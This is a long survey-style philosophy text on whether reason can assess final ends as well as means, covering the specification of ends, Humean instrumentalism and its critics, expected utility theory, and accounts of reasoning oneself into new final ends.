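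Some deliberation does not divide into steps like this. Jagannathan, in a dissertation on Aristotle, describes Marta, whose retired teacher has given her a small library. Some of the books are unlikely to interest her, and her friend Luis likes Russian history. She rules out a book on Stalin because a previous reader has written all over it. Then she finds an illustrated book on the royal hunt whose covers are falling off, and decides to have it rebound for him. She started from the books and deliberated her way to a generous act, without first settling what generosity requires and then looking for a means to it.

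Jagannathan compares this with a geometer's search for a construction. The geometer has no set procedure, but can recognise success because the construction has to meet the requirements of the problem. On this account, deliberation is an open-ended search for a particular action that realises the end, and specifying the end is one of several things that may happen during the search. This is probably a better description of how people think than Russell's three parts, but those parts could still describe how Marta would justify her decision afterwards. She wanted to be generous, giving Luis a present he would enjoy was a way of being generous, and rebinding the book would make it fit to give.

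### What makes one specification better than another

Ruth's choice of the fourth version over the second is arbitrary unless she has a reason for it. But that reason may seem to depend on some further end, in which case the four versions would be rival means to that end, and specification would be ordinary reasoning about means.

Richardson's dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, argues that a good specification fits the person's other ends. Ruth also values honesty and gets on well with Owen's wife, so the fourth version suits her better than lying or lending the money. But fit alone can't make a specification good, because the second version might best fit the ends of someone who cared above all about being liked.

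The end itself partly determines what it requires. Jagannathan contrasts ends that are worth choosing for their own sake with an end such as being in Prague, which puts no limits on how one gets there. If trying to buy a ticket to Warsaw reliably produced a ticket to Prague, a person who wanted to be in Prague should try to buy a ticket to Warsaw. Being a good friend does limit what Ruth can do, because whatever she does has to be an instance of friendship and not only lead to it. If she keeps Owen's affection by lying to him whenever the truth is awkward, she is not being a good friend. She can work this out by thinking about friendship, without bringing in a further end.

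This rules out some versions but leaves more than one. People who agree that friends should be honest with each other may still disagree about whether Ruth should phone Owen's wife. Wiggins relies here on what he calls situational appreciation, a grasp of what matters in the particular case that no universal rule could replace. Crifasi (1998), in *Are Ends Subject to Deliberation in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics?*, objects that Wiggins's account leaves the virtues with no common end, and so with no common standard when they conflict. A single highest end could supply that standard without being a universal rule, because circumstances would still affect how anyone could pursue it. A wise person would therefore still need situational appreciation.

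Whether this helps Ruth depends on how definite the highest end is. If it is simply living well, she has to specify that too, and she needs a way to tell a good specification from a bad one.

Russell answers more directly. He describes practical wisdom as a family of skills for finding what it would be beneficial to do here and now, and says we need these skills to make an end specific "in a genuinely beneficial way". On this view, the fourth version is better if it does more good. This seems right, but Ruth must then already have some ability to tell what is good for Owen and for the friendship. Specification uses that ability and does not explain where it comes from.

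### Whether specification can reject an end

In an example of Richardson's that Jagannathan discusses, a college student does more than keep her end and fill in the details, which is all that specifying it would seem to mean. Charlene has always wanted to become surgeon-general, the chief public health officer of the United States. She discovers that she would have to cheat in organic chemistry to have any chance of getting into medical school, but refuses. On reflection, she realises that she does not want to join a profession to win the respect of people who would have no qualms about cheating. She has also done much better in history and philosophy than in science, and she settles on a career in law.

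Jagannathan doubts that this is deliberation in Aristotle's sense, because Charlene has not yet decided to do anything, such as sign up for a course to prepare for the law school admission test. This is a reasonable point about Aristotle, but Charlene still had reasons for giving up a lifelong goal. The example is limited, though, because she keeps a more general end, something like having a fulfilling career. She gives up on becoming surgeon-general because it now looks like a poor version of that end, and she hasn't asked whether a fulfilling career is worth wanting.

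Specifying an end can also give someone reason to revise their general ends. Millgram's doctoral dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), argues that learning what the objects of one's desires really are can reveal an incompatibility that rationally requires revision. Ruth may have wanted both to be a good friend to Owen and never to make him angry. She could comfortably hold both ends while they were vague. Once she sees that a good friend would refuse the loan, and that refusing would make him angry, she can't fully achieve both. She has to revise one of them, but the conflict doesn't determine which.

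A person might also find that every version of an end is unacceptable. Suppose a man wants to get even with his brother. He considers what that would involve, such as ruining the brother's wedding or telling their mother about an old debt, and finds that he can't bring himself to do any of it, so he drops the idea. In a sense he has rejected the end by specifying it, but he did so because he already disliked cruelty, and a crueller man could go through the same list and choose to ruin the wedding.

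Specification covers more cases if it starts from a more general end. If everyone wants to live well, then revenge, a career in medicine and a life of self-indulgence are all possible versions of living well. Someone who rejects one of them is correcting their view of what living well consists of. Wiggins describes the self-indulgent man's mistake in roughly this way. Whether someone has refined an end or rejected one then depends partly on how general an end we start from. But "living well" rules out much less by itself than "being a good friend" does, so specifying it depends almost entirely on the standard for telling good versions from bad ones.

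Cammack raises a related problem for this way of reading Aristotle. If deciding what counts as the end is one of the things toward the end, it is hard to see what deliberating about the end itself would be, and Aristotle's distinction between the two disappears. Like Hämäläinen, she thinks Aristotle rules out deliberating about ends but not other ways of thinking about them. Her evidence is that when he discusses what happiness is, he uses verbs for considering, searching and defining, but never the verb for deliberating.

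The vocabulary is not decisive, because in III.3 Aristotle also calls deliberation a kind of search. But if Cammack is right, we can reason about an end by specifying it, without deliberating about it.

### Whether an instrumentalist can accept this

Williams held that a person has a reason to do something only if it serves or relates to some motivation the person already has. Yet his list of what deliberation can do includes specifying an end, as in his example of the entertaining evening, and he called the results "constitutive solutions". As Hills notes, the kinds of thinking on Williams's list can also change what a person wants. So Williams can accept a great deal of specification and still hold that reasons depend on existing motivations.

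An instrumentalist can make the same move. If constitutive means count as means, then refusing Owen honestly is a means to being a good friend, just as playing one measure is a means to playing the sonata. Richardson anticipates the worry that he has won only a "purely verbal victory". An opponent could grant that people deliberate about ends and still deny that deliberation can rationally change those ends.

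One of Jagannathan's arguments suggests that specification isn't always a search for means, even in this wide sense. Suppose Charlene wants a fulfilling career, and decides to look for one that doesn't take up too much time because she also wants time for environmental activism. Her new goal is a more specific version of the old one, but she wants the shorter hours for the activism, not for the sake of a fulfilling career. So a more specific end need not be a means of any kind to the more general one. The instrumentalist can accept this too, since Charlene already wants time for activism, and Williams's list also included working out how to combine different wants.

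The remaining disagreement is about whether a specification can be mistaken by a standard independent of what the person wants. Suppose Ruth adopts the second version and keeps Owen's affection for thirty years with well-judged lies, and none of her other ends suffers. If she wanted to be a good friend, and not just to be liked, an instrumentalist can agree that she has failed, because she was wrong about what her own end required. But if she stops caring about being a good friend and is content to be liked, the instrumentalist has no criticism of her end itself. Anyone who thinks she is still making a mistake needs a different argument, because she no longer has the end she was specifying badly.

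Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, says that the doctrine's appeal depends on how rich our notion of an end is. This seems right in Ruth's case. If her end is to be a *good* friend, even an instrumentalist has to let her make value judgments to pursue it. The instrumentalist only adds that these judgments give her reasons because she cares about being a good friend.

### How much judging of ends this involves

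Ruth has compared four versions of friendship and judged three of them worse. If she comes to value being honest with Owen for its own sake, as part of the friendship, she has assessed a final end and not only a means. So a wise person who specifies ends well does judge ends, including some final ones. But she always judges a more definite end by a less definite one she already holds, along with her own sense of what is good. She could judge whether the friendship is worth keeping by treating it as one part of a good life. She can't assess her most general end this way, because she has nothing more general to judge it by.

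Specification can also do little when an end is already precise. If the hospital manager wants a low average wait for its own sake, and means exactly the figure the hospital publishes, there is nothing left to specify, however bad the results are for patients.

A vague end can also be terrible. Someone who wants to make a rival suffer can follow all three of Russell's steps by working out what would hurt that person most, settling on public humiliation, and planning it well. Russell could say this is not practical wisdom, since the result is not beneficial. But he would then be relying on a judgment about what is good for people, and the schemer did not need that judgment to specify the end.

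## Instrumentalism: the view that reason judges only means

Instrumentalists think that even the schemer who wants his rival to suffer may be making no mistake in reasoning. They think he can use reason to work out how to humiliate the rival and what he would lose by it, but not whether the rival's suffering is worth having for its own sake. The most famous source of the view is Hume's *Of the influencing motives of the will*, in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), although scholars disagree about whether Hume was an instrumentalist himself.

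### Hume on reason and passion

Hume sets out to prove that reason alone can never move us to act, and that it can never oppose a passion. By passions he means ordinary desires and aversions as well as violent emotions such as rage.

Hume recognises only two kinds of reasoning. In mathematics we reason about relations between ideas, and elsewhere we reason from experience about causes and effects. A merchant who adds up his accounts is doing arithmetic, but he does it because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. Causal reasoning depends on desire in a similar way. Someone who expects pleasure from a thing wants it, and then uses reasoning to find what might bring it about. If she cared about neither the cause nor the effect, she would not care that one led to the other. Hume concludes that "the impulse arises not from reason, but is only directed by it".

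Hume infers that reason cannot hold back a passion either, because only a contrary impulse could do that and reason cannot produce one. He concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Hume also argues that a passion cannot be contrary to reason, because only a representation can disagree with the facts and a passion does not represent anything. A belief represents the world as being a certain way, and it is false if the world is not that way. Being angry, however, no more refers to something else than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does.

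Hume allows that a passion can be called unreasonable in two senses. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, as when a man fears a burglar but has only heard the cat. Or someone acting on the passion may choose means that will not work, because he is wrong about what causes what. In both cases, strictly speaking, the judgment is at fault, not the passion. Hume thinks the passion gives way once we see the mistake. For example, someone who longs for a fruit because he expects it to be delicious stops longing for it when somebody convinces him that it isn't.

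If a passion involves neither kind of mistake, we cannot use reason to justify or condemn it. This is why Hume says it would not be contrary to reason for him to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger", to choose his own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness, or to prefer what he admits is a lesser good to a greater one. He isn't recommending any of this. He bases morality on sentiment, so he can find a preference monstrous without finding it irrational.

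But people often seem to overrule a desire by thinking. A father who badly wants to sleep gets up at three in the morning because he judges that he should see to the baby. Hume replies that some passions, such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, are so calm that we mistake them for reason. On this view, the father gets up because a calm passion is stronger than his wish to sleep, and what we call strength of mind is the habit of acting on calm passions when they conflict with others.

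Hume could describe the hospital manager in the same way. When she decides that a lower average wait is not worth having if the sickest patients wait longer, a calm concern for patients has prevailed over her wish to meet the target. This explanation is possible, but her calmness doesn't favour it, because she would feel just as calm if she had reasoned her way to a true conclusion about the target. We need the earlier arguments to choose between the explanations, and those arguments have gaps.

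### Whether Hume was an instrumentalist

Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, argues that Hume's arguments lead to a stronger conclusion than an instrumentalist can accept. An instrumentalist thinks there is one kind of practical reasoning, from ends to means, and that anyone who rejects its results is making a mistake. Hume concludes that reasoning never produces practical results. So on Millgram's reading, Hume denies that there is any practical reasoning, even about means.

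Suppose, in Millgram's example, that he wants a persimmon, knows there is one on top of the refrigerator, and has no competing desire, but does not come to want to fetch it. An instrumentalist would call him irrational. On Millgram's reading, Hume would not. Most people's desires do respond to news about means, but for Hume this is a fact about human psychology, not a rule of reason. Millgram thinks the image of the slave also fits this reading better, because a slave can report where the fruit is but cannot order the master to get it.

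Christine Korsgaard, who defends a view of practical reason based on Immanuel Kant's, also denies that Hume was an instrumentalist. Radcliffe (1997), in *Kantian Tunes on a Humean Instrument*, defends the traditional reading against both of them. She defines instrumentalism as the view that reason's only practical function is to find the means to ends that something else sets. She denies that an instrumentalist must also believe that rationality requires people to take those means. She also cites Hume's remark that people, "in adapting means to ends, are guided by reason and design".

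Part of this disagreement is about what "instrumentalism" means. Hume seems to be an instrumentalist by Radcliffe's definition, since he plainly thinks that we use reason to find means and that passion supplies the ends. It is hard to see how he could be one by Millgram's stricter definition, because Hume insists that even a passion based on a mistake is not itself unreasonable.

Most modern instrumentalists want the stricter view, and with good reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality gives John Broome's example of a man in a burning hotel. He wants to live and knows he must leave through the window, but he sits on the sill singing happily until the flames reach him. He has no false belief, so Hume has nothing to criticise, yet the man's reasoning has clearly gone wrong. In the entry's opposite case, a driver takes a highway to get to Memphis, falsely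 believing that it goes there. He is mistaken about the road but perfectly rational in how he acts on his belief.

Hume's arguments would not persuade an opponent. As Millgram points out, someone who believes in practical reasoning will ask why it could not be a third kind of reasoning, alongside reasoning about mathematics and causes. They could also ask why an emotion cannot both represent the world and move us to act, as fear seems to do when it presents a dog as dangerous. Millgram thinks Hume took his premises for granted because of his theory that thoughts represent things by resembling them, much as pictures do. Few philosophers now accept that theory, so instrumentalists need another argument.

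### Fehige's argument from welfare

Fehige defines instrumentalism as the view that we cannot use reason to assess ends, with one exception. We may use reason to favour one end over another if having that end would affect how far we attain our ends.

His argument depends on what he means by desire. On his account, a person desires something if she would be pleased by imagining it fully and vividly, in a cool hour and undisturbed by other thoughts. She need not be thinking of it now. A plumber still loves his children while he concentrates on a dripping tap. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

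1. Nothing makes a person's life go better unless she gets something out of it. Sunshine is no use to someone who is wholly indifferent to it and to everything it brings.
2. Only two things meet this condition, namely pleasure and getting what one wants.
3. Pleasure is not the whole of it. Suppose a dying writer struggles to finish a book that she wants people to read after her death, and you throw the typescript away as soon as she dies. You have harmed her, though she feels nothing.
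4. Everyone desires pleasure, because nobody can fully imagine a pleasant state without feeling some of it. So pleasure is one of the things we want, and a person's welfare consists simply in getting what she wants.
5. It is rational for a person to do what she believes is best for her.
6. So it is rational for her to do what she believes will best fulfil her desires.

Fehige extends this to the desires themselves. On his view, a person has reason to change a desire only if she would be better off with a different one, and being better off means having more of her desires fulfilled. He asks for a case in which someone has reason to change a desire even though the change does not promise more fulfilment, and says he knows of none.

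The second premise is the weakest. The sunshine example shows that a person must care about something before it can benefit her, but not that caring is enough. Perhaps a life goes better when a person cares about something that is also worth caring about. If so, someone who spent forty years collecting bottle tops, and enjoyed it throughout, might still have had a better life if she had loved something more worthwhile. This view meets the condition in the first premise, and Fehige's examples do not rule it out.

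The fifth premise also faces an apparent counterexample. A doctor who stays in a city during an epidemic, while believing that it would be better for her to leave, doesn't seem irrational. Fehige can reply that if she ardently wants to help her patients, staying fulfils her desires and so is good for her after all. That protects the premise, but only by treating what most people would call a sacrifice as a benefit to the doctor.

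Fehige also appeals directly to intuition. If a man wants to be rid of his toothache, knows that only aspirin will help and has no reason against taking it, it would be bizarre for him to deny that he should take it. And if an aspirin would serve none of his past, present or future desires, it is hard to say why he should take one. The second example is convincing, but perhaps only because nobody thinks that swallowing an aspirin is worthwhile in itself. Suppose instead that feeding his baby would serve none of the man's desires. Many people would say that he still has a reason to feed her. An instrumentalist has to say that he is a dreadful father and that the rest of us have reason to step in, but that he is not ignoring any reason of his own.

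### What an instrumentalist can say against an end

Instrumentalists can still criticise ends in several ways. Suppose Martin wants to row alone across the Atlantic.

- He may have a false belief. If he wants to make the crossing because he thinks nobody has done it, he should lose interest when he learns that people have.
- He may not have imagined it properly. Perhaps he has pictured the cheering crowd at the harbour but not two months of salt sores. If the full picture leaves him cold, Fehige would say that he never really had the end.
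- It may conflict with his other ends, such as being at home for his daughter's first year.
- It may be infeasible, because he has a bad heart and would not get past the Canaries.
- It may cost too much, in money or in the time he could have spent on everything else he wants.

The last two criticisms can apply even to a final end. In *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, Hubin (2001) describes Amelia, who wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother for its own sake. Achieving it would take so much effort that she would have to give up all her other ends. She knows it is hopeless, but as long as she values it she keeps trying. She would achieve more of what she wants if she stopped valuing it, so she has an instrumental reason to get rid of a final end. This does not show that the end is wrong in itself, a criticism that Hubin says an instrumentalist cannot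 make of a final end.

Instrumentalists and their opponents can disagree about what has happened when someone thinks hard about an end. Fehige discusses Richardson's example of a politician who plans to impress voters by helping the homeless. As the politician thinks about how homeless people live, he becomes disgusted by the idea of using them for his campaign, and he wants to help them whether or not he wins. Richardson says that deliberation has given the politician a new final end, while Fehige says that the politician has discovered what his ends already were. Fehige questions in what sense someone ever wanted a thing if he would stop wanting it as soon as he looked at it a little harder.

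Although they agree that the politician should now help the homeless, the difference is more than verbal, because Fehige's description makes instrumentalism easier to defend. On that description, any improvement in our ends that comes from understanding them better is a discovery about ourselves. But it also has the odd result that a child who has longed for years to be an astronaut, and would hate it if she understood what it involved, never wanted to be one.

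Fehige's wise person would put considerable effort into shaping her own ends. He approves of the Stoic philosopher Epictetus's advice to want events to happen as they do happen, and says that a habit of bringing will and world into harmony "qualifies as wisdom". So instrumentalism allows the wise to revise their final ends, but it leads them to consider whether an end is likely to be satisfied. A man who wants to humiliate his rival has more reason to drop the idea if the rival has moved to Australia than if he lives next door.

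### Expected utility and the two patients

Decision theory gives instrumentalism a mathematical form. An option's expected utility is the sum, over all its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability multiplied by its utility:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

Utility here is a number that represents how strongly a person prefers an outcome, not a measure of usefulness or pleasure. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences satisfy a few axioms, we can assign utilities so that she always prefers the option with the higher expected utility. One axiom, transitivity, requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Another, independence, requires that if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when the rest of the gamble is the same. The axioms concern the pattern of her preferences,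 so they apply in the same way whether A is a cure for malaria or a saucer of mud.

Suppose a drug cures an illness with probability 0.9 and a placebo with probability 0.4. Tom wants to recover, so we give recovery a utility of 1 and continued illness a utility of 0. The expected utility of each option is then the probability that it cures him, which is 0.9 for the drug and 0.4 for the placebo, so he takes the drug. Vera wants to stay ill, so her utilities are reversed. For her, the expected utility of each option is the probability that she stays ill, which is 0.1 with the drug and 0.6 with the placebo. She takes the placebo, and both choices are consistent with the axioms of expected utility theory.

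The choice of 1 and 0 makes no difference to Tom's decision. If we gave his recovery a utility of 100 and his illness 20, the drug would score 92 and the placebo 52, so he would still take the drug. Side effects could change his mind. Suppose recovery is worth 10 to him, illness is worth 0, and the drug causes nausea that lowers the utility of either outcome by 6. The drug now scores (0.9 × 4) + (0.1 × −6) = 3, and the placebo scores 4. Tom can want to recover as much as before and still rationally choose the placebo, even though it is less likely to cure him.

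If Vera wanted to be ill only so that her daughter would visit, an instrumentalist could tell her that the daughter would come anyway. But suppose she wants to be ill for its own sake, and wants it more than anything she could do in good health. Her preference is strange, though the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined stranger ones, and instrumentalism gives her no reason to change it. She would be making a mistake by her own standards if she took the drug, just as Tom would by his if he took the placebo when the drug had no side effects.

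### Broome on whether consistency rules anything out

In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), John Broome distinguishes extreme Humeans from moderate ones. Both believe that no single preference can be irrational, but only moderate Humeans believe that some combinations of preferences are. Someone who accepts the axioms of decision theory but lets Vera want whatever she likes is a moderate Humean. Broome objects that the moderate position is unstable, because requiring consistency excludes nothing unless some preferences are irrational because of their content.

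Nina, for example, prefers the museum to swimming, swimming to the cinema, and the cinema to the museum. This seems to break transitivity, and the usual complaint is that someone could exploit her. If she has a museum ticket, she will pay a pound to swap it for a cinema ticket, another pound to swap that for a swimming ticket, and a third to get the museum ticket back, so she loses three pounds and ends up with the ticket she started with.

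Nina replies that going to the cinema when she could have gone to the museum feels like playing truant, which she enjoys, while going to the cinema when she could have gone swimming just feels lazy. These are two different outcomes for her, so her preferences do not run in a circle. Anyone accused of breaking transitivity could give a similar defence. To show that Nina is irrational, we would have to insist that rationality requires her to be indifferent between the two trips to the cinema. That would rule out a preference because of its content, which a Humean says we cannot do.

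Watching what people do will not settle the matter. Hubin imagines a spa that charges a dollar to enter each room. Arnold pays to enter the Jacuzzi, then the sauna, then the swimming pool, and then the Jacuzzi again. Nobody thinks he has been cheated, because he wanted a short time in each. Yet he behaves just as someone who was being exploited would.

The natural question is whether Nina really cares about playing truant. If she has made up this concern, her preferences do run in a circle and she has made a mistake. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* defends moderate Humeanism in a related way. Decision theorists assume that the description of a choice already includes everything that matters to the person choosing, so it is not their job to say what should matter to her.

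This reply works only if there is a fact about what Nina cares about beyond what she chooses. Nobody could offer her a choice between going to the cinema instead of the museum and going to the cinema instead of swimming, because each outcome depends on what else was on offer. Economists who define preference as a disposition to choose therefore have trouble explaining what it would mean for her to prefer one to the other. Fehige has less trouble, since he can ask which of the two she would be happier to imagine. So Broome's objection does not seem to refute every moderate Humean. But it shows how little consistency requires, since a person can satisfy the axioms by caring about enough small differences.

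### Korsgaard's argument that something must require the end

Korsgaard's *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* contains a more radical objection. She argues that nobody can be required to take the means to an end unless there are also principles that direct us to adopt certain ends. If she is right, it is incoherent to say that reason requires only that we take the means to our ends.

Part of Korsgaard's argument, which Hubin quotes and answers, is that a principle cannot guide us if we cannot break it. Suppose a person's end is whatever she wants most, and what she wants most is whatever she actually does. Then everything she does serves her end, and she cannot fail to follow the instrumental principle. An instrumentalist therefore has to separate a person's ends from what she actually pursues, and Korsgaard considers two ways to do so. If the person's ends are what she has reason to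 want, there are reasons for ends after all. If they are what she "really wants", the instrumentalist has to say that she ought to pursue what she really wants even when something else tempts her, and that "ought" is not about means.

Hubin thinks we can easily separate ends from conduct without giving reasons for ends. Amelia keeps saying things to her mother that cause arguments, although she does not want to argue. She also tries to keep the peace because she mistakenly believes this will make her mother less overbearing, when only standing up to her would work. Her conduct therefore differs from what she pursues, which in turn differs from what she values for its own sake, so an instrumentalist can tell her that she is going wrong.

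This still leaves the question of why she ought to pursue what she values. Hubin restates the problem as three claims that an instrumentalist might be tempted to accept together:

1. Reason supports something only because it serves one of the agent's ends.
2. An end cannot give us a reason to take the means unless there is a reason for the end.
3. There are no reasons for final ends in themselves.

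Together they imply that nobody has a reason to do anything. The second claim has some intuitive support. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, remarks that one is not genuinely required to take the means to ends one merely happens to desire. If Vera absent-mindedly took the drug and recovered, few people would say she had failed to do something she ought to have done.

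Warren Quinn described a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees. The man doesn't want to hear anything, and the disposition gives him no reason to turn the radios on. Hubin replies that a disposition to act is not the same as valuing something, just as a man who regularly falls asleep in meetings does not thereby value sleeping in them. Fehige similarly says that a desire has to involve feeling. These replies answer the original example, but Quinn could change it so that the man feels pleasure whenever he turns on a radio and regret whenever he misses one, and still ask why these feelings should give him a reason.

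### Hubin's reply

Hubin rejects the second claim, borrowing his answer from a dispute about what makes a law valid. A parking rule is valid because the council made it under powers granted by a higher law, which may be valid because of another law. Eventually we reach a basic rule that nothing else makes valid. The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen thought we have to presuppose that this rule is valid. H. L. A. Hart thought this was a mistake. He held that the basic rule is the standard officials use to tell which other rules are valid, and that it is neither valid nor invalid itself but simply accepted. Hart compared it to the metre bar in Paris, which was the test of whether other measurements in metres were correct.

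On Hubin's view, final ends work in the same way. Calling an action rationally advisable for Amelia just means that it stands in the right relation to what she values for its own sake. Her final ends are neither rationally advisable nor inadvisable. They are facts about her psychology, and actions can be advisable relative to them even if no reason supports the ends themselves.

Hubin admits that calling an action rationally advisable, in his sense, does not endorse it. He would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons that those values give them. He also thinks that there are other ways to assess what people do. So someone could accept his whole account, agree that the placebo is rationally advisable for Vera, and still say that she is unwise to want to be ill.

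### Coherence and having a reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry separates the question of whether a person's attitudes fit with one another from the question of what she has reason to do. Both sides can easily confuse the two. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and mixes tonic with petrol that he believes is gin. His attitudes are coherent, but he has no reason to drink the mixture.

Korsgaard's argument is strong against anyone who says that Vera simply ought to take the placebo. It is much weaker against someone who says only that she would be incoherent if she intended to stay ill, believed that she had to take the placebo to do so, and refused to take it. Kant's examples include a doctor who intends to cure a patient and a poisoner who intends to kill someone. If either refuses to take the necessary means, he is incoherent in the same way. But nothing requires the poisoner to have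 his end, and he can also become coherent by giving it up, so coherence does not require him to commit the murder.

Korsgaard explains the requirement by saying that to will an end is to commit oneself to bringing it about, so a person who then refuses the means breaks her own commitment. But the poisoner can make such a commitment too, as long as he thinks he has a reason to kill. This explanation seems to need only that people believe their ends are worth pursuing, not that some principle really directs them to those ends.

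She could still ask why anyone should be coherent. The philosopher Michael Bratman answers that incoherence is a failure to govern oneself, and that we have reason to govern ourselves. If he is right, an instrumentalist has accepted a reason that does not depend on what the person wants. Joseph Raz suggests instead that incoherence, like poor eyesight, only shows that someone is not functioning well, and need not go against any reason. An instrumentalist can accept Raz's answer more easily.

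### Whether there is an instrumental norm at all

Stephen Finlay doubts that there is anything here to explain. The Stanford entry lists him among those who hold that instrumental incoherence is conceptually impossible, because someone who does not intend the means she believes necessary to an end does not really intend that end. On this view, the man on the windowsill may wish to live, but he does not intend to. If nobody can break the instrumental norm, it is doubtful that it is a norm.

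This would undercut Korsgaard's argument, because she starts from a requirement to take the means and argues that it depends on requirements on ends. Hubin's account would lose less, because Amelia fails to take the means to her end by being wrong about what they are, and Finlay's view allows for that kind of failure. Standing up to her mother would still serve her ends better, but this would be a fact about what works, which Hume could have accepted.

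Finlay may be wrong about the man on the windowsill. People who are depressed, enraged or distracted seem to fail to take steps they know are necessary for an end without giving up the end. A student may intend to finish her thesis, know that she has to write to her supervisor today, and not bring herself to do it. Finlay could say that her intention to finish lapses in the afternoon and returns in the evening. This is possible, but it seems more natural to say that she intended to finish all along and let herself down.

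Even if there is an instrumental norm, it might not be the only one. James Dreier argues that it has a special status, because we could not give reasons to a person who never drew conclusions about means from her ends. He infers that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental. The Stanford entry questions that inference, and a comparison with belief shows why. A person who never accepted what followed from her other beliefs would be impossible to argue with, but it does not follow that all evidence consists of what she already believes. Similarly, Vera may need to be able to reason from ends to means before anyone can give her a reason to do anything, but that leaves open whether one such reason is that illness is not worth wanting.

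## Reasons for taking up or giving up a final end

Nobody has yet explained how Vera, who wants to be ill for its own sake, could reason her way out of wanting it. Telling her what she will lose by being ill is ordinary reasoning about means. David Schmidtz, Henry Richardson, Elijah Millgram and Agnes Callard each describe a way people reason themselves into new final ends or out of old ones. An instrumentalist will suspect that people who do this have only found a better way to serve some deeper desire they already had.

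### Choosing an end in order to have one

Schmidtz's Kate, the teenager who settles on surgery, starts with an end that she can achieve only by acquiring another one. Schmidtz calls the first end maieutic, from the Greek for midwifery. Choosing a subject at university and finding someone to marry are other examples. Kate reasons about means throughout. She wants a career, and surgery would be one, so she has a reason to make surgery her end.

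The instrumentalist may reply that she never comes to pursue surgery for its own sake, and still operates only to have a career or something to live for. Schmidtz's best answer concerns Kate's husband. When she was single she wanted somebody to love, and liked to say that there were plenty of people to choose from. If her devotion to him were only a means of having somebody to live for, then after he died in a car accident she would drop it and look for a replacement, but she can't. Her devotion has outlasted the purpose she let it grow for, so she doesn't hold it merely as a means to that purpose.

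Schmidtz compares possible ends by how much they would give a person to live for. Bob thinks being high on drugs is good in itself, but he has a reason not to pursue it, because it would leave him less able to pursue or care about anything else, and nobody could depend on him. One could say much the same to Vera. A chess grandmaster may be completely satisfied with chess only because he has lost the capacity to find anything else important. A less important goal is sometimes the better choice. Coaching children's football may give someone more to live for than trying to end world hunger, if the larger task overwhelms her. If nothing stands out, Kate may do best to pick something and hope to grow into it.

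Schmidtz argues that we should want things to live for because having them strengthens our will to survive. We first want to survive out of instinct, but survival later becomes a means to practicing surgery, being married and whatever else we have come to care about. This reasoning is circular, but Schmidtz thinks the circle is harmless because each step is a factual claim about what helps what. He compares the original instinct to a launching pad, which a rocket no longer needs after takeoff.

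A man's feud could fit the same circular pattern. Hating his rival motivates him to get up each morning, and he has to stay alive to keep hating him. Schmidtz does not claim to rule this out. He says he has shown that final ends can be "rational as choices, not as ends per se".

Schmidtz uses only means-end reasoning, so an instrumentalist can accept nearly all of his account. Fehige and Hubin also allow that a person can have instrumental reasons to acquire or drop a final end. But if Schmidtz is right, instrumentalists should stop saying that reasoning has to take final ends as given.

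### Revising ends to fit one another

Richardson's reasoner starts with all her ends, together with her considered judgments about what is good, and any of them may have to change. Garver, in *Practical Reasoning About Final Ends*, a review of Richardson's 1994 book of the same name, sets out three objections that the book tries to answer:

- Ends are what we deliberate from, so they cannot be what we deliberate about.
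- Our ends are too different to compare without a common measure, and if there were one, they would all become means to getting more of it.
- Justification has to stop somewhere, so nothing can justify an ultimate end.

Richardson responds to the first objection by describing people whose ends change while they work out what to do. Someone who wants his country to be secure asks what he could do about it himself, and comes to value acting courageously for its own sake. Charlene, who gave up medicine for law, is another example.

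The second objection comes from the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Richardson replies that Sidgwick wrongly assumed that our most authoritative judgments must also be our most general ones, when some of the firmest are about particular cases. Suppose one of Joan's ends has always been never to depend on anybody. She breaks her hip, and for a month a neighbour does her shopping and stays to talk. Joan is more certain that this was a good month for both of them than she ever was about independence. She stops wanting to be independent in everything and settles for paying her own bills. She has used a particular judgment to correct a general end, without measuring the two on one scale.

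As for the third objection, Richardson thinks the reasoning doesn't have to stop at any particular place. Joan decides when she has thought enough, and she could start again next year. Garver points out that not everyone will welcome this, because further reasoning could lead people to give up an end they had secured by reasoning. Some may prefer to keep the end safe by accepting it without reasons.

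An instrumentalist could say that Joan had always wanted company and that her pride was getting in the way. This may be true, but Joan concluded that the month was good, not that it gave her something she already wanted. To redescribe her reasoning, the instrumentalist has to treat her judgment as an expression of a desire. Joan's story doesn't rule this out, since she would probably think and act the same way whether or not her judgment expressed a desire.

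Considered judgments improve coherence only slightly as a test of whether an end is worth having, because the feuding man's firmest judgment may be that his rival deserves to suffer. Garver complains that Richardson defends deliberation about final ends without saying what those ends are. The dissertation *Practical Reasoning Through Coherent Goal Specification* (2001) raises a different problem, which is that a small change in circumstances can radically change which set of ends is most coherent. If Joan gave up independence in March and took it up again in May because the neighbour had moved away, she would be choosing the most coherent set each time, but she would look foolish, because a reasonable person needs some stability as well as coherence.

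### Learning from experience what is worth wanting

Joan learned something from being looked after, and Millgram thinks people generally find out what matters in this way. In *Practical Induction* (1997), he argues that we can generalise from experience about what is worth wanting, much as we generalise about anything else.

An earlier article, Millgram's *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning* (1993), describes how this works. Michelle looks after plants in offices. When a tree had lost almost all its leaves, she pruned it, watered it and applied rooting hormone. Her aim at first was to save the cost of replacing it, but the tree's recovery thrilled her, and she ended up wanting to care for trees and, more generally, to bring living things back to health.

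Pat was a dancer who supported herself as a waitress. She began each new job with enthusiasm, soon hated it, fought with the boss and got fired. She couldn't pay her rent or run her errands. She noticed that she was crying all the time and concluded that she must be doing the wrong thing. She quit her next job on the first day, before taking an order.

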